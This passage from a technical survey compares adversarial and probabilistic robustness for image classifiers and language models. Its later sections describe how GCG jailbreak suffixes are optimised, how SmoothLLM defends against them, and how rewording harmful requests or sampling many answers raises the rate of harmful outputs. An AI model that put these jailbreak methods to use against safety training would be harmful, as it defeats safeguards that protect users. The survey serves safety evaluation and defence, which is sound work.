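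The CVaR network kept 33% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD but none against an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's loss, so its resistance to PGD was probably gradient masking.

A flat decision boundary can explain why adversarial training also protects against noise, while noise training gives little protection against attacks. Suppose all 3,072 pixel values matter equally. Uniform noise of radius 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.018 per value, so it crosses a boundary 0.086 away in L2 distance only about once in a million samples. An attacker who can change every value by 8/255 can move the input by 1.74, about 20 times farther. Noise training has almost no failures left to correct once the boundary is 0.086 away, but adversarial training has to push the boundary past 1.74. Noise would almost never cause a failure at that distance, which is 96 of its standard deviations.

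Real boundaries are not perfectly flat, and adversarial training at one perturbation limit doesn't guarantee better performance under every disturbance. For example, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues did worse than an ordinary one under strong noise.

### Which images to count

Robey and colleagues rated training with random changes more favourably than *PRBench* did, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of images. Their main score is the share of all test images that keep the right label in at least 99% of random draws. On CIFAR-10, their network scored 88.6%, a PGD-trained network 82.3% and an ordinary one 79.2%.

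Zhang and colleagues object that the count includes images the network misclassifies even without noise. Dividing each score by the network's clean accuracy approximately removes these images and changes the order. The PGD-trained network now leads with 97.6%, followed by Robey and colleagues' network with 94.4% and the ordinary one with 83.9%.

Leaving out images that the network misclassified without noise shows how much damage the noise does. An operator who wants to know how often the system will be right has to include them. With those images included, the PGD-trained network in the table does worst of the five at a noise radius of 0.03 and much better than the first three at 0.12. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points, so "robustness for free" is a slightly generous description.

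### Rankings among hardened networks

Attack results separate adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones, and noise results mostly show the same division. Among adversarially trained networks, attack results are a much weaker guide to failure rates under noise. Of the seven such networks in *PRBench*'s CIFAR-10 comparison, AT-PR had the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack (44.0%) but also the lowest failure rate under noise of radius 0.12 (4.5%). Adversarial logit pairing had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (48.4%) but failed more often under that noise (6.8%). Among correctly classified images, the networks' ranking under AutoAttack was nearly the reverse of their ranking under noise. The comparison included only one network per method, so some of the small differences may be chance.

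*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AT-PR and reports, based on 38 networks, that it improves robustness under noise more than worst-case training does. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes the idea as searching for the widest peak in the loss instead of the tallest. Worst-case training uses the example with the highest loss it can find, while AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the example with the largest ball of errors around it.

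The volume calculations for formally proved regions showed that the size of the largest ball can be a poor measure of how many errors a high-dimensional space contains. Training on wide regions might still help in practice. In the *PRBench* comparison, it reduced failures at a noise radius of 0.12 from 5.2% to 4.5%, kept 2.5 percentage points more clean accuracy than PGD training, and took about five times as long.

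A newer method gives up more resistance to attacks. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues use gradients and added noise to sample adversarial examples at random, and give slightly less weight to those with very high loss. The table compares this method on ResNet-18 with three established forms of adversarial training. Two of them, TRADES and MART, add penalties for predictions that change under attack.

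| Training | CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD | CIFAR-10, failures at noise scale 0.2 | CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD | CIFAR-100, failures at noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.8% | 23.0% | 22.5% | 53.1% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 22.7% | 26.7% | 43.8% |
| MART | 51.3% | 21.7% | 26.9% | 48.2% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 32.5% | 19.4% | 17.5% | 40.2% |

On both datasets, the new method has the lowest adversarial accuracy and also the lowest failure rate under noise. A buyer choosing by adversarial accuracy would therefore reject the network that fails least often under this noise. At the smaller noise scale of 0.1, however, the new method's advantage on CIFAR-10 almost disappears, with a failure rate of 4.5% compared with 4.7% for PGD training.

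The theory behind the method is a simple bound on the error rate. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss on that input is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the average loss under noise is 0.01, at most 1.4% of noisy inputs can be errors. This bound justifies minimizing the average loss under noise, which is ordinary noise training.

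The practical version instead weights each adversarial example by e^(−βL), where L is its loss, and the paper suggests β = 0.001. Even an example with a loss of 10 then gets 99% of the weight of one with no loss, so the method is almost unweighted adversarial training on sampled examples. Removing the weights raised the failure rate from 32.9% to 36.0% for a larger network on CIFAR-100 but made no real difference for ResNet-18. The improvement seems more likely to come from how the method samples its examples, or partly from chance, than from weights that hardly vary.

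Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested more realistic disturbances on images of bowel tissue. The results depended heavily on the disturbance. A ResNet-18 with 90.7% clean accuracy kept the right label 77.0% of the time when the colour saturation changed, but only 40.2% of the time under motion blur. They didn't run attacks or use adversarial training, so their study can't connect adversarial robustness with probabilistic robustness.

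They also compared it with a ResNet-50 that was more accurate on clean images. The larger network did clearly better on out-of-focus images, but the two were within one percentage point of each other under motion blur and changes in saturation. Higher accuracy on clean images did not reliably mean higher accuracy on disturbed ones. A score for small pixel changes, from an attack or from random noise, may predict performance under motion blur no better than clean accuracy does.

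### When someone chooses the input

All these comparisons treat an attack as a way to learn about noise. Someone who runs attacks to test security can reasonably reply that the failure probability under noise is irrelevant to them, because an opponent searches for a failure instead of drawing changes at random. If the opponent has the network's parameters, can search for as long as necessary and can submit the exact pixels, one reachable failure is enough, whether the errors fill half of the perturbation set or 10^-1574 of it. The network of Robey and colleagues would be a bad choice against this opponent, despite its excellent results under noise.

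*adversarial attacks and optimal control*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates the difference with the property company Zillow, which relied on automatic price estimates that looked good on average. A commentator quoted in the post says the company mistook "an adversarial environment for a random one". Sellers can reject offers that are too low and accept those that are too high, so the average error on all houses is a poor guide to the error on the houses the company ends up buying.

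The post also links the two environments by deriving that an exponential decrease in the risk of failure makes an attack only linearly harder. Under the half-space formula, for example, reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million moves the boundary from 3.1 to 4.75 standard deviations away. The attacker then needs a change only about 54% longer, even though failures are a thousand times rarer.

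This reply is correct for an opponent with those powers. But the usual test also assumes that the opponent starts from an image somebody else chose and may change each pixel only slightly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that most papers on defences against small changes don't connect those rules to a specific security concern. It asks researchers to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, whether the attacker chooses the starting input, and who moves first.

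Their examples rarely fit the standard test. In one, someone illegally streaming a boxing match wants to evade software that recognizes copyrighted video. Viewers will put up with cropping or a large border, so the pirate can change the video more than the standard attack does, which keeps each pixel within 8/255 of its original value. A network with perfect adversarial accuracy at that limit could still miss the stream.

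An attacker who can choose the starting image is also more likely to succeed than the attack success rate suggests. The strongest version of PGD had a 9.6% success rate against the hardened MNIST network described at the start. If an attacker can pick from 20 random digits that the network classifies correctly, there is an 87% chance that the same attack works on at least one.

### Attackers with limits

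The size of the error region matters again when the attacker is weaker. Suppose an attacker can't see the gradients and is locked out after 100 guesses. If random changes to an image cause an error 2% of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 random guesses succeeds. If the rate is one in a million, the chance is about 0.01%.

The low failure rate under noise still isn't a guarantee, because black-box attacks don't have to guess at random. If an attacker can draw from the noise distribution, the failure probability is only the minimum chance of success. A defender who relies on a query limit would have to test the best query-based attacks within that limit.

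Two attacks that look equally successful in a purely digital test can differ greatly when the attacker's precision is limited. Suppose an attacker prints a pattern and a camera photographs it, adding random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the image's 3,072 values. If the boundary is flat and the intended image lies 0.05 beyond it, the attack still works 99.4% of the time, because only error perpendicular to the boundary matters. If the adversarial region were instead a ball of radius 0.25, the photograph would almost always miss it, because the random errors have a total length of about 1.1.

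Rossolini's measurements are relevant here, though they used larger values of κ than the reference point. Noise centred on the attack's direction is more like an attacker's imprecise attempt than a camera's ordinary noise. For 20-step PGD on ResNet-50, an average of a quarter of the disturbances pointing 58 degrees away from the attack still caused errors. Directions that close to the attack make up less than 10^-10,000 of all directions, so random noise would never point in one of them. But 58 degrees is a wide margin for error for someone aiming in the attack's direction, so a region with negligible probability under noise can still be easy to hit on purpose. A real printing test would still be necessary, because glare and camera angle shift many pixels together, unlike Rossolini's noise.

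A security problem can become one of probability again when the attacker has to move first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model defines a fixed distribution of inputs. If the pirate settles on a set of crops and borders before the streaming service trains its detector, the service can sample from that set to measure the detector's failure probability under the pirate's distribution, and can reduce it by training on the samples. But if the pirate can test new crops against the finished detector, the measured rate is no longer reliable once the pirate changes the mix.

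## Language models: one successful prompt against a rate of failure

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has 50,257 of them. Tokens can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the continuity argument that puts a ball of errors around every adversarial image doesn't apply to prompts. A prompt can be the only one that causes a failure. In GPT-2, a 20-token prompt has about a million neighbours that differ from it in one token, and all of them could be harmless.

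"Nearby" also needs a definition. A paraphrase can change every token of a request without changing its meaning, while adding the single token "not" reverses it. Researchers count changed characters, vary the layout of a prompt or have another model reword it, depending on their purpose.

The output is random too. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a chatbot usually draws one at random from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce nine refusals and then a harmful answer. Each prompt x has its own failure rate f(x), and the failure rate in use is an average over the prompts that people send:

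failure rate in use = Σ D(x) · f(x)

where D(x) is the probability that the next prompt is x. A successful attack supplies one prompt. Running that prompt many times gives an estimate of f(x), but D(x) has to come from somewhere else. If users typed tokens at random, a particular 20-token prompt would come up about once in 10^94 tries. Text is easy to copy, though, so a prompt that nobody would have typed by chance can become common within a day of someone posting it online.

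### How easily an optimised prompt breaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. One white-box method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a suffix of apparently meaningless text to the request. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would help most, and swaps tokens until the model complies.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, measured how well such suffixes survive small changes. They took suffixes that GCG had found for two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, and altered 5% to 20% of the characters at random. They inserted new characters, replaced scattered ones or replaced a continuous block. The attack success rate fell by at least half at nearly every level. With 10% of the characters altered, it fell below 1% for at least one kind of change. (The paper's text and a figure caption disagree on which.)

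The adversarial images that Tabacof and Valle tested were more robust. But altering 10% of the characters is a large change for a model that reads tokens. If a suffix has 20 tokens of four characters each, changing eight random characters affects about seven tokens. A suffix that differs in only one token might still work.

The SmoothLLM defence runs the model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority. Let α be the probability that an altered copy gets no harmful answer. With an even number of copies N, the defence succeeds with probability

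Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time if α is 0.8, but only 37% of the time if α is 0.4. The vote therefore helps only against jailbreaks that random changes usually undo.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if and only if at least k of its characters are changed. They call this a simplifying assumption, and it is false whenever two working suffixes of the same length, for the same request, differ in at least k characters. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) develops a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM that better fits suffixes that usually fail after random changes but occasionally still work.

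### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Models also fail without any attack. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse them. They recorded the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely token, then drew 10,000 random answers to each request. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

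| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Like an attack success rate, the figures for 10,000 answers count each request once, however many of its answers are harmful. The judge's mistakes can also inflate them. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 10,000 harmless answers. But the judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms can't explain most of the rise for Llama-3.1-8B unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's answers more often.

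Angell and colleagues then estimated each request's failure rate by importance sampling, drawing answers from a copy of the model altered to fail more often. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and safe examples, and added it to the copy's activations as it generated answers. As with images, they weighted the failures to correct for the change in distribution. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

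In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. They train a copy of the model to make the event more common, with a penalty for moving away from the original. Many of their test events were simple, such as a particular token appearing in the answer, so they could establish the true probability independently. For such events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

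A copy can learn one way of failing and miss others, just as an attack can miss a failure region, and the estimate is then far too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their check on the weights can't detect this.

Other methods don't need a sabotaged copy. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly modifies whole answers, but when Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with probabilities below about 10^-5, it never produced any of them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations to estimate which unfinished answers are most likely to end in a failure, and regularly shifts sampling towards those. This resembles the splitting methods for images.

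### Random prompts with a fixed answer

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate the probability that a random prompt makes a model output a fixed target token. Their models always output the most likely next token, so f(x) is either 0 or 1.

Estimating a rate of failure requires an exact definition of "random prompt". Wu and Hilton specified eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, English words in random order and Python tokens ending in a colon. In all eight, each token is independent of the others. They tested three models, with one, two and four layers. They ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and distribution to get reference probabilities, and the targets were individual tokens, up to 256 of them, with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could use roughly 65,000 model runs,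 so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. ITGIS treats each position in the prompt separately and raises the probability of tokens that, judging by the gradient, favour the target. MHIS turns GCG into a sampler. It proposes similar token swaps but accepts them at rates that depend partly on how likely each prompt is under the original distribution.

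The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find a prompt that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's final activations for 65,536 prompts and splits each into two parts, one along an important direction and one containing the rest. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial activations. QLD then calculates the share of these that would produce the target. The result is reliable only if the two parts are independent. The second method is simpler and fits a Gaussian curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

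Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average loss across the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
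| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation on all three models. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, rescored the methods with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero, so they didn't need the adjustment. For the rarest targets, the importance sampling methods often found no successful prompt and returned zero. Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of prompts. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat all earlier methods on the one-layer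 and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, QLD beat their method because QLD tends to overestimate.

QLD and this form of splitting don't have to produce a real prompt, so a nonzero estimate from them doesn't prove that a failure exists. But this also lets them estimate the probability of failures that are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so both an attack and an importance sampler would fail. Treating the output as random, however, gives the chosen output a probability of 2^-256.

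*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate probabilities without running any inputs through the network. The method approximates how each layer changes the distribution of the activations. With about as much computation as 5,695 plain samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. So far it works for simple networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, which are very different from a trained language model.

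### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

A developer might test 1,000 prompts before releasing a model that will receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the failure rate of each prompt in a small sample and call this rate the prompt's elicitation probability. They then forecast the highest failure rate among the prompts in a larger sample.

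Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's failure rate p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

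Suppose the line puts the worst of 100 prompts at a failure rate of 10^-8 and the worst of 1,000 at 10^-4. Ten times as many prompts halved the exponent, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase halves it again. The worst of 10,000 prompts should fail 1% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 should fail 10% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts with one random answer each would probably have found no failures.

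To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, a failure meant producing one specific harmful sentence, because a single run of the model gives its probability. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

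The forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. These failure rates were high enough to measure with 100 to 500 answers per prompt, so the forecasts had less room to be wrong.

Many small failure rates can also add up. Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk as the probability of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one answer:

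1 − (1 − f(x₁)) · (1 − f(x₂)) · … · (1 − f(xₙ))

If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, running each of them once has a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, although an evaluator who ran only one of them would almost certainly see it pass.

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. An attack doesn't draw its prompts from that distribution. If you added one GCG prompt with a 90% failure rate to the 1,000 test prompts, the fitted line would imply that prompts like it turn up about once in a thousand, even if no user would ever write one. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find failures "too rare to ever come up in practice" and can also miss failures by searching in the wrong place. They also acknowledge that they didn't test their own method on changes in the kind of prompts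 that users or attackers send.

### When ordinary users change the wording

Rewording a prompt can greatly change its failure rate, even when the new wording isn't meant to cause a failure. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. The estimated failure rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10^-12 for the original wording and 1.5 × 10^-3 for the worst of the 25 versions.

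The lower of those estimates is doubtful, because the checks used only 10,000 plain samples and couldn't confirm a rate anywhere near that small. Picking the worst of 25 versions also exaggerates how much rewording a request typically changes the failure rate. But plain sampling confirmed that the versions with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A low failure rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the request in general.

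Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict how bad the worst of the other 70% would be. But they split the 7,725 versions at random, which would normally leave versions of the same request on both sides. Predicting the failure rates of entirely new requests would be harder.

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to harmless classification tasks. They tested three open models on 200 variants of each example, made by changing the prompt's layout or adding typos, invisible characters or markup. They kept only tasks on which the models did well with clean prompts and lost more than 1% of their performance under the changes, so the results can't show how often such changes reduce performance.

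Zhou and colleagues' main finding is that these changes to a prompt often shift a model's outputs in a consistent direction as well as scattering them. Suppose a prompt has a margin score of −3, but its variants average −1. The failure rate then depends on how widely the variants scatter around −1, and a calculation centred on the original prompt would underestimate that rate. They therefore subtract a constant from the affected logit to offset the shift. This correction doesn't always help, and on some tasks the changes to the prompt improved accuracy.

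They also derive a guarantee. With probability 1 − φ, none of m inputs has its output move by more than

C + cγ · √(2n · ln(2m/φ))

where C is the largest average shift, c the most that any one of the n input values can change, and γ the Lipschitz constant. If γ refers to Euclidean distance, as is usual, this is weaker than a guarantee that involves no probability at all. A change of at most c in each of n values has a length of at most c√n, so the output can never move by more than cγ√n. For 200 inputs and 95% confidence, the second term of the formula alone is more than four times that. Measuring the average shift is useful, but this bound adds nothing to the worst case.
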